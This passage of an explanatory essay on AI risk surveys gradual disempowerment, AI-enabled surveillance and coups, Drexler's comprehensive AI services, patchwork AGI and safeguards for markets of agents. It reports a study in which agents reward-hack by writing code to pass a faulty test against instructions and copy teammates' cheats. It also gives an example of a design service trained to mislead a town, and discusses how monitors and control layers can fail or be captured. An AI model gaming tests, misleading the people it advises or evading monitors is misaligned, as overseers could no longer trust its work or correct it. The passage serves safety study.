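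This argument requires no AI capabilities beyond those of 2022, but it does require that AI increase danger overall. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately do not estimate the net effect, and AI might also reduce danger by helping people detect pandemics or check that countries are keeping to treaties. An increase in danger could be serious but impossible to see in the historical record. If AI raised the chance of a major nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.6% a year, there would be one extra war per thousand years on average. The expected loss of life would be very large, but no one could confirm the increase from a few decades without a nuclear war.

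*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Narrow systems and models with uneven abilities already cause some of these harms.

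Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose that each year AI adds d units of damage to institutions and people repair a share ρ of the existing damage. The damage then levels off at d/ρ. If d is 2 and ρ is 10%, the limit is 20. If AI also weakens courts, journalism and elections, and ρ falls to 2%, the limit rises to 100. The argument for catastrophe therefore relies on AI weakening people's ability to repair harm, or adding new harm ever faster. It also assumes the collapse would be permanent, which is a much stronger claim. Societies have recovered from world wars and plagues, and there is no obvious reason why present AI would stop survivors of a collapse from ever rebuilding.

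Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a different route to catastrophe in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that advises managers, then let it replace the managers because automated companies make decisions faster. Once companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing are mostly automated, they start trading with each other. This "production web" eventually needs no human workers or customers. It keeps expanding and uses up or destroys things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No AI plans to take over, and each company is only trying to produce more.

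The story depends on competition being so strong that no owner, government or group of governments can slow the companies down. That is hard to believe while the companies still need permits, courts and police protection, but easier if the companies are very useful to governments that also compete with each other. The story also assumes machines much more capable than today's AI. They must manage companies, improve their own software and do the physical work of an entire industrial economy. No single system has to do all of this, but together the systems must cover almost every productive task.

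### Does gradual disempowerment bring generality back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Companies, governments and culture serve people's interests partly because they cannot function without people. Employers have to attract workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people choose to repeat them. Laws and votes matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they work better when institutions need people. If AI replaces people in all these roles, institutions could stop serving human interests without anybody deciding that they should.

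If people lose influence in one area, they could also find it harder to regain it in another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and governments funded by taxes on AI could pay less attention to voters. AI could produce most of the arguments people hear about whether to change this. Social media feeds already affect what people read, although experiments have found only modest political effects.

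Kulveit and colleagues say that people would lose influence because machines would outcompete them in almost every role in society. The economic part of the argument depends on this, because people who still do essential tasks that machines can't do can demand high wages and threaten to strike. In Jones and Tonetti's data, labour still receives more than half of the income in US private business, although machines do most of the tasks.

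Disempowerment through the labour market therefore requires systems that together can do nearly everything people can. This general capability can be spread across many systems, without a single AGI or a power-seeking AI. The uneven models of 2026 could start the process but not complete it while important gaps in their abilities remained.

People could lose political influence sooner, because a government does not need everyone's work equally. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are an imperfect precedent. They depend less on taxing citizens, and some have been able to ignore public demands or buy off opposition. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found any. Revenue from AI might likewise do more harm where citizens already have little control over their government.

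Average income can also hide large differences between people. If the remaining essential work employed only a tenth of the population, those workers might be powerful while everyone else had little to bargain with. Partial automation could reduce most people's influence without reducing the influence of humanity as a whole.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

A ruler who wants to suppress opposition needs to automate far fewer tasks than an economy contains. Dictators have always needed informers, censors, police and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers, about one for every 60 inhabitants, but they still could not read or listen to everything. Language models can sort through far more messages than they could, and facial recognition can follow people across a city.

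Governments started using these tools well before the latest AI models. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose research Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite, counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. Later, the places that had bought more of it had less unrest in conditions that would normally have encouraged it. This is fairly good evidence that a narrow technology can help an authoritarian government keep control, though it does not show that the government would otherwise have fallen.

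Even with surveillance, a ruler still needs people to make arrests and shoot at crowds. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a small group needs to seize or keep power. Robots able to police a whole country would need a wide range of physical skills, which current systems lack. But partial replacement could be enough if a regime already has a loyal minority. For example, if it needs 100,000 people to control a capital and only 40,000 are loyal, machines that do the other 60% of the work would remove the need to persuade anyone else. Those machines would not need to be capable of unrelated work such as childcare or scientific research.

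Repression could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of ten million deaths. China's famine of 1959–61 killed perhaps 30 million people, partly because officials were afraid to report how little food there was. AI could help a government silence such warnings, though the government could also use it to detect a famine earlier.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as a possible existential catastrophe. Besides effective surveillance, such a regime would have to control the whole world or survive competition with every other country, deal with disputes over succession, and prevent its own security services from taking over. Limited AI makes long dictatorships more likely, but permanent global rule remains improbable without machines that can replace nearly all of a ruler's supporters.

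### Would people notice and correct the harm?

The best objection to the slow scenarios is that people have time to respond. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. Hautsch and Horvath (2017) found in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* that these pauses tend to interrupt price trends but don't calm the market, and that the mere possibility of a pause changes how traders behave. After the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that could see US missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could no longer cause a false reading in both views at once. Governments can also cooperate, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

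But people often fix only the fault that just caused trouble. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems mistakenly traded on test data. It added a check for that problem without reviewing its other systems, and less than a year later it lost sixty times as much. Military secrecy makes learning harder. Podvig could not determine whether the institutions that manage Russia's nuclear weapons have learned from their own false alarms.

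Correction also requires somebody with the power and the motive to act. The exchanges had both, because crashes were bad for business and regulators could impose common rules. A country that fears an attack may not want to slow its weapons down unless its rivals do the same, and the countries may have no way to check each other's software. A government that benefits from surveillance may notice its effects and want them to continue.

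Slow change is a good reason to doubt that misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks will add up to permanent collapse, since many people suffer from them and want them fixed. It gives much less protection against nuclear war, where people may not get a second chance, or against repression, where those who suffer most have the least power to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would be hardest to correct late, because people would need to act while governments and companies still depended on their work.

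## Could a collection of AI services replace a general agent?

Gradual disempowerment would require machines that together can do nearly everything people can, but no single machine would have to do it all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how such a collection might develop and calls it comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is any task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a page or designing an engine part, and the client may be a person or another program. The collection becomes comprehensive when it can supply any service people ask for, including building new services.

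Drexler argued against an idea that I. J. Good put forward in 1966 and Nick Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They imagined an AI that improves its own design, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far exceeds human ability. Drexler agreed that AI might improve very fast, but he saw no need for a self-improving agent.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

AI research and development consists of many different tasks, such as devising training methods, collecting data, searching for better network designs, writing tests, designing chips and monitoring products in use. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and every advance gives developers better tools for the next one. One program might find a better training method, which developers then use to train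 a better chip designer. The technology as a whole improves faster and faster, although no system rewrites itself. Economic models of automated research likewise track the level of a technology without assuming that it belongs to a single machine.

The argument assumes that AI can eventually automate any human task. Drexler's opponents assume this too, so it does not favour either side. Drexler adds that a self-improving agent would be harder to build because it would have to do all the work of a research organisation, and combining that work in one system would hide its complexity without reducing it.

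Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. The services together could do whatever a general agent could. If someone wanted something new, development services would work out what the person meant, suggest a design, train and test a system, and improve it after release. The whole collection might well count as one general system by Burnell and colleagues' standard. CAIS is therefore an argument that general capability doesn't require a general agent, which is different from arguing that the world could be transformed without general capability.

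The collection would need a way to match requests to services. Neural networks can represent words, pictures and products as long lists of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. Drexler suggests, only as a possibility, doing the same for tasks and services, so that each request goes to the services with the closest lists. A request with no close match would go to the development services. Online shops already search billions of products this way, but choosing a product is much easier than breaking an unfamiliar problem into parts.

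### Learning, competence and translation

Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" mixes up learning and competence. A child seems intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because he already knows what to do. An expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities by training a system, stopping the training and releasing a fixed version.

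Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. The manufacturer gathers data from all its cars, trains a new version of the software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars collect experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to learn anything by itself. In CAIS, the development services could therefore do much of the learning that released systems such as GPT-5 cannot. This would work less well for an assistant on a year-long project, which has to remember what happened last week and cannot wait for the next version.

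Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. An ideal translator would know about chemistry, law, sport, history and human motives, but its task would still be to translate a given text, and it would have nothing to do after that. Training for speed and quality would push it to spend its computing time only on the text.

Translation is a favourable example because it has a clear end. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it. Running a company is different because it has no natural end and affects almost everything around it.

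### Building a bridge in bounded steps

Drexler describes how AI services could design complex engineering projects while people make the main decisions. The table applies his scheme to a town that wants a bridge, and extends it to construction and maintenance.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ask about traffic, budget, floods and appearance, and write a brief | Whether the brief describes what the town wants |
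| Specification | Turn the brief into loads, clearances, cost limits and safety rules | Which requirements can give way if they conflict |
| Design | Generate designs, simulate wind and traffic, and search for flaws in each other's work | Which design to build, given its costs and risks |
| Construction | Plan the work, order materials and compare measurements with the drawings | Whether each stage is good enough to continue |
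| Use | Read sensors, report cracks and save the results for later designs | When to repair or close the bridge |

Each service does a limited job, delivers the result and stops. The service that simulates wind does not need information about how the town will pay for the bridge, and no service needs the goal of getting the bridge built. A single agent that did the whole project would have to perform the same tasks internally, where people would find it harder to check them.

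How developers train the design service affects whether it learns to mislead the town. Suppose a design would be worth 10 to the town if it were built. An honest description has a 50% chance of winning approval, and a description that plays down the risks has a 90% chance. If training rewards the expected result, the honest description scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the misleading one scores 9, so the service learns to mislead. If training instead rewards the value of the design assuming the town accepts it, both descriptions score 10, so misleading the town doesn't raise the score. Drexler recommends the second rule for AI advice in general, but he expects competition to work against it because companies often earn more from advice that people like than from advice that is good.

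He also accepts that people will let machines make decisions where seconds matter, as in missile defence or share trading. For slower decisions, he argues that a system able to choose well could also suggest several excellent options, so leaders would gain little by letting it decide. This is convincing for a town council that has months to compare three designs, but less so where people approve whatever the machine recommends and so have little real control. Israeli officers reportedly approved targets this way, after about 20 seconds each.

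### Would a general agent add anything?

Drexler expects general agents to add little value. People want AI to drive a car, prove a theorem or care for a patient, and no single service requires every skill. They do need a general way to get new services, but CAIS already includes one. Keeping the parts separate also lets engineers test a vision system before they install it in a car, reuse it elsewhere, and have rival systems criticise each other's proposals. Another service could coordinate them behind one interface, so customers might not notice any difference from a helpful general agent.

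The claim that comprehensive AI services could do whatever a general agent can is partly true by definition. If "comprehensive" covers everything an agent could do, no agent can do more. The more important question is whether separate services, with people making decisions between them, can match the speed, price and reliability of one system that carries out a whole project. Drexler argues from the advantages of specialisation in companies and modular design in software, rather than from a direct comparison of the two kinds of AI. General systems could still outcompete specialised ones.

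### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler never claimed CAIS would be safe by default. Better services would help criminals and hostile governments as well as the people defending against them. Useful services could also threaten jobs, privacy and military security, even if nobody meant any harm. Other services might please the people they hurt, as addictive games already do. Drexler suspects this problem may have no good political solution, because customers want the product.

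Connected services might also begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and he thinks researchers need to study which combinations are dangerous. Some people might create an agent on purpose, for example by telling a highly adaptable system to make as much money as possible.

Finally, services that can build any kind of AI could build a dangerous general agent. Drexler thought people would probably create AGI unless others prevented it, because so many researchers want to. He hoped that by then the world would have equally advanced services for detecting and containing it. CAIS is therefore only partly reassuring, because even if general agents were a poor investment for nearly everyone, one reckless developer might cause a disaster if the defences were not ready.

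### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one kind of model turned out to be able to translate, summarise, program and answer medical questions.

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he thought its general idea still fit how AI was developing. People mostly used the new models for limited tasks, and adapted them to those tasks with extra training and instructions. The models' broad abilities had made it easier to produce specialized systems. AI was also helping to develop AI, for instance by generating text to train other models, but no model was rewriting itself.

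But he said language models had weakened one of his 2019 arguments significantly, though not decisively. He had argued that fitting general ability into one agent would be needlessly complex, and language models showed how a single system could hold a wide range of skills. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them, even though AI services had made them less valuable. Language models also brought a new danger, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act like an AI bent on conquest, whether or not it has any goals of its own.

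Drexler offered CAIS both as a prediction of where AI was heading and as advice on how to build it. The rise of language models weakens the prediction more than the advice. Developers can still divide a project into bounded tasks and have a general model perform each one, although they lose the protection that comes from using parts with only narrow abilities.

Drexler's later work concentrates on advice about how to use advanced AI safely. In January 2025, he argued in his online essay series *AI Prospects* that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe, but will not have to trust it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a collection of 27 articles from two years, treats intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". On this view, people can direct even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. *How (and why) to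 read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one foundation of his thinking.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services instead of one independent agent. That fairly describes how most people have encountered AI so far. But a few general models now power many of the services, and software agents that plan and act with little supervision have become common.

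### Patchwork AGI

Drexler mostly describes collections that people design. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry more about collections that form without a plan. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), cites Drexler as a forerunner and suggests that general capability may first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI.

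In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the documents, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A single model with the right tools could now do all of this, so the example shows how agents can combine their skills, but the task doesn't require several of them.

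Markets might create such groups of AI agents because the strongest models cost too much for routine work. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks. A small model can do 900 of them for one cent each, and the other 100 need a large model that costs 20 cents per task. Using the large model for everything would cost $200, while using the small model wherever possible would cost $9 + $20 = $29. The company has a good reason to buy a variety of agents and a program that distributes work among them. If large models became much cheaper, the saving would shrink, but Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might still be slightly cheaper.

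Agents also need a way to find and work with each other. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make this easier by letting software from different developers exchange requests and use the same tools. Networks of agents will stay small if connecting them remains difficult, but they could grow faster than people can develop safeguards if it becomes very easy.

Patchwork AGI might emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a much better program for coordinating them. It might not need a central coordinator. The network of agents could also hire people for physical work or specialist advice. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow tasks.

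Tests of individual models would miss this kind of AGI, so the paper recommends watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information would be another warning sign. The paper does not give a numerical threshold for "wide enough", so people would still disagree about what counts as general. It also does not measure how close existing networks are to this kind of AGI.

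### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, starting with the design of the market. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or carelessly. Automatic pauses would stop sudden surges of activity, much as the exchange's five-second pause stopped the flash crash. Agents could also pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with material already in it would pay a higher fee than one that added something new.

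The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to switch it off. The third is monitoring by independent human overseers and by software that searches for dangerous clusters. The last consists of outside rules on liability, insurance and the concentration of computing power.

The proposals have weaknesses, many of which the paper acknowledges. Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, so every useful connection is also a possible escape route. People may not be able to check millions of transactions. Careful agents may cost more than careless ones and lose customers to them. Anyone who controlled the central enforcement system, including agents that captured it, could switch off the safeguards or use them for other purposes.

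Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same weakness defeats every layer, one in ten gets through. Tomašev and colleagues want failures to be largely unrelated, but they also see an advantage in agents that are copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Copies also share blind spots, so monitors built on the same model as the agents they watch might miss the mistakes that matter.

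### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. Its 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could stay honest by submitting a correct program, which would fail that one test, or by reporting the faulty test. An agent cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer on that test.

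Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. A separate experiment tested three models with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

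| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for luna is much higher than its rate when working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

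One agent cheating is enough to start the spread in a large team. In another experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. If each agent had a 1% chance of cheating, independently of the others, there would be a 92% chance that at least one agent in a team of 256 would cheat.

Catching the cheat did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass, and no correct solution could pass. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when it had labelled it as accepted.

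Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

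These results are strong evidence against assuming that agents approved one at a time will be safe together. Luna followed the rule in 93% of cases when working alone but broke it in 94% after seeing an accepted cheat. The choice of model still matters, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

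The experiments are weaker evidence about how often this happens in real work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The teams also consisted of copies of one general model, whereas CAIS would include many different services, so a flaw in a translation service might not spread to a service that designs bridges.

The teams also differed from the arrangement Drexler recommends. He worried that AI systems might collude to deceive people, and argued that this would be difficult among many different systems with separate information and no memory of earlier rounds. Vaid's agents copied one another, with no evidence of a joint plan, but separating agents seems to reduce copying too. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen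 an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Agents share records so they can build on each other's work, and separation limits this. Vaid therefore suggests keeping the shared record but accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse a wrong acceptance. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Removing rejected cheats from the record might reduce it further, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

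## Do specialised systems hold out against general ones?

If a single general agent does the same work as Drexler's collection of bounded services faster, better or for less money, companies and armies will buy the agent, even if the services would be easier to control. Several of Drexler's critics expected general agents to outcompete the services, and AI has changed enough since 2019 that we can now check many of their predictions and his.

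### Why tools might turn into agents

Google Maps compares possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that very advanced AI could work the same way, as a tool that finds the best action and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then take the action. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will replace tools because they are worth more to their users and learn better.

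AI agents that act without human approval are worth more than systems that need it, partly because people are slow. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes for a task and a person needs one minute to approve the result. Removing the person makes the process 11% faster. If a better AI does its part in six seconds, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast. Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where each player has a chess program as a partner, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including clicks on the wrong square.

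Choosing actions also helps a system learn. Suppose it must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where "safe" becomes "unsafe". With randomly chosen examples, it needs about a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it chooses its own examples, it can test the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat, so ten are enough. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, which learned to play Go like a professional by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

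Drexler accepts much of this but denies that it leads to general agents. He points out that people can approve a fast response in advance. US planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it allows for an almost immediate strike. Developers can also let a system explore during training and then release a fixed version for a limited task. In his 2023 review of the report, he added that language models had acquired broad knowledge of the world from text, with little or no learning through action.

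Gwern's argument has since regained some support. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model by rewarding it for correct answers to problems and letting it work out which steps to try. Its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 71%. So learning through action does make models much better at some things. But each exercise ended with an answer, and the method did not require a system with goals beyond the problem.

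Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI* (2022) considers the idea that intelligence and agency are independent and that intelligence is the hard part to build. This idea supports Drexler's position, since very capable services could then exist without agency. It also makes those services less likely to stay that way, because anyone who had one could easily add agency.

### Can people divide the work into services?

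In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one at a time, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used his own comments on Drexler's ideas as an example of work that is hard to divide among specialised services. While writing, he had to keep an overall impression of the ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing. It is not obvious how a service that understood the ideas could pass this changing impression to another service that wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so it might be more efficient to put those abilities in one system, which could then learn new tasks quickly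 without retraining. And a service that combined all the others would need a broad understanding of the world, so it might itself become the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Ngo had no objection to systems with many parts, but he expected training to find better parts than those people specify and understand. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report in the same month, made a similar point about training systems "end to end". A spoken-language translator, for example, could consist of a speech recogniser, a text translator and a voice generator. If each is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time, and the recogniser discards the speaker's tone, which the translator could have used. A single network trained on the final result can learn what to pass on. Shah thought this approach had already prevailed in computer vision and language. He expected services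 to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later.

Drexler replied that end-to-end training works for one task, but that a general system has to do many unrelated ones. He saw no compelling advantage in training a single system to drive and to hold a witty conversation. Separate parts could also learn from situations that are rare in any one task. A car trained only on roads may seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would benefit from a separate model of how people behave.

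Some of the evidence in Drexler's own report favoured general systems. Google had trained one translation model on twelve language pairs, and it did almost as well as the best single-pair models without being larger. Another translation system contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and learned to send each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Drexler took this as evidence that even a single system benefits from division of labour. But the experts specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning that no engineer had chosen, as one would expect from Ngo's argument.

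### General models caught up in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison, because Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in 2024 and a version of its general model, Gemini, in 2025. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves only geometry problems.

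| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42 (silver medal) | 35 of 42 (gold medal) |
| Form of the problems | people translated them into Lean | ordinary language |
| Time | minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions |

OpenAI got the same score in 2025 with an experimental general-purpose model. The problems differ from year to year, and specialised systems were improving too. One from the company Harmonic, built around Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The results therefore show that general models had caught up with specialised systems, without needing anyone to translate the problems for them, but not that general models had overtaken them.

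By 2026 general models had progressed from contest problems to research. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture among the achievements of that year's frontier models.

Specialised software is still useful alongside a general model. Lean can't come up with a proof strategy, but it can reject a faulty proof, so people can trust a long proof without checking every step themselves.

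### Specialists still lead in proteins, weather and chess

Ngo later observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that several of AI's grand challenges had fallen to systems far less general than people had expected. His first example was chess, where specialised programs are still far ahead of general ones. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament between eight general-purpose models, organised by Google's Kaggle. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at roughly 1,200, about that of a casual club player. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated above 3,500. General models have improved since the tournament, but they had more than 2,000 points to make up.

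The gap does not come from the type of neural network, because a transformer, the type behind most language models, can play chess very well if it learns nothing else. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a transformer on ten million games that the chess engine Stockfish had annotated. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

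The leading systems for predicting protein structure and weather have become broader while staying within their fields. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules, whereas AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on more than a million hours of atmospheric data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. Some specialisation still helps within weather forecasting, as Google DeepMind's hurricane model showed.

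Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language model, working without specialised tools, beats the best specialised models at predicting protein structures or the weather. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has trained a specialised model, and many scientists use general and specialised models side by side. In these fields, general models are coming to build and use specialised systems more than they compete with them.

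### What became of models trained for one industry?

In language and programming, general models overtook specialised ones quickly. The table compares three well-known industry models with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| Field and test | Industry model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: short programs, correct at the first attempt | Codex (2021): 29% | 67% |
| Finance: linked questions about company reports | BloombergGPT (2023): 43% | 76% |
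| Medicine: questions in the style of the US licensing exam | Med-PaLM 2 (2023): 86.5% | 90.2% |

These comparisons are uneven. GPT-4 was probably much larger than Codex or BloombergGPT, and in medicine it used an elaborate prompting method. None of the industry models was purely specialised either. Codex was a general language model that OpenAI had trained further on code, and about half of BloombergGPT's training text was unrelated to finance. But customers compare the products they can buy, whatever their size. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex in 2023 and told users to switch to its general models. Codex is now the name of a coding agent that uses those models.

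Much the same happened in law. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, worked with OpenAI on a custom model of American case law. In 2025 it reported that seven general models beat the system it had originally tested on its own benchmark, and it began offering models from several developers. Harvey still sells a specialised product, but the specialisation is increasingly in the documents, instructions and checks around the model.

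Small specialised models remained in use for narrow, repetitive jobs. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was worse than BloombergGPT at picking out the names of people and companies in financial text, and that a far simpler model trained only for that job beat both.

### Data, transfer and cost

Three things explain most of this pattern, and the first is the form of the data. A general model learns mainly from text, code and images, which include most of what people have written about law, medicine and programming. An industry model therefore needs useful data that the general model has not already learned from, such as a company's private records. But text contains little of the detail in protein structures and air-pressure readings that predictions require. Chess programs can generate as much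 data as they need by playing games.

Whether specialised systems hold out also depends on transfer, which is how much learning one task helps with another. Answering a question about a company's accounts takes careful reading, arithmetic and a grasp of what the question means, so training on other subjects helps. Training on programming helps a model write proofs, especially in Lean. But training on contract law does almost nothing to improve a wind forecast. Drexler was right that some tasks have little in common, but he underestimated how much most office and research tasks share.

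Specialised models are also cheap to run. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, has about 37 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a neural network learns. DeepSeek's general model V3 uses about 37 billion, a thousand times as many, for every word or part of a word it produces. GraphCast can make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Even if a general model could forecast equally well, using it to produce thousands of forecasts a day would be expensive.

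Specialised models can also hold out by being cheaper or faster, even where general models are better. In October 2025 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model that it said was four times as fast as models of similar ability. These advantages may not last, because general models keep getting cheaper, but the newest and strongest ones are expensive for routine work.

Specialised systems should last longest in fields with plenty of non-text data, where knowledge from other fields helps little and users need fast or frequent answers. Mathematics turned out not to be such a field, because it shares more with programming and ordinary reasoning than chess does. It had once looked like one because AlphaProof could generate its own practice problems.

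### How companies build AI products in 2026

Most advanced AI products now combine general and specialised systems. A general model interprets the request, plans the work and uses other software, such as a search engine, a calculator, a proof checker or a protein model. It may also hand parts of the job to other models. *AGI Systems*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, treats general intelligence as mainly a problem of integrating such components, and presents combining specialised parts as a way to overcome the limits of single models.

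Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such arrangement. A lead agent, running the company's largest model at the time, divided a research question among several agents that ran a smaller model and searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90% better than the large model alone. But it processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain came from doing more work. Anthropic also found that teams were less suited to most coding tasks, which had fewer parts that agents could do independently. This supports Ngo's point about work that doesn't divide easily, though only for some tasks.

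Clark quotes a company called Noeri, which claims that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the strongest single models at much lower cost. If that holds widely, it would support Drexler's view. But the models being directed may include large general ones, so the result would not show that narrow components alone are enough.

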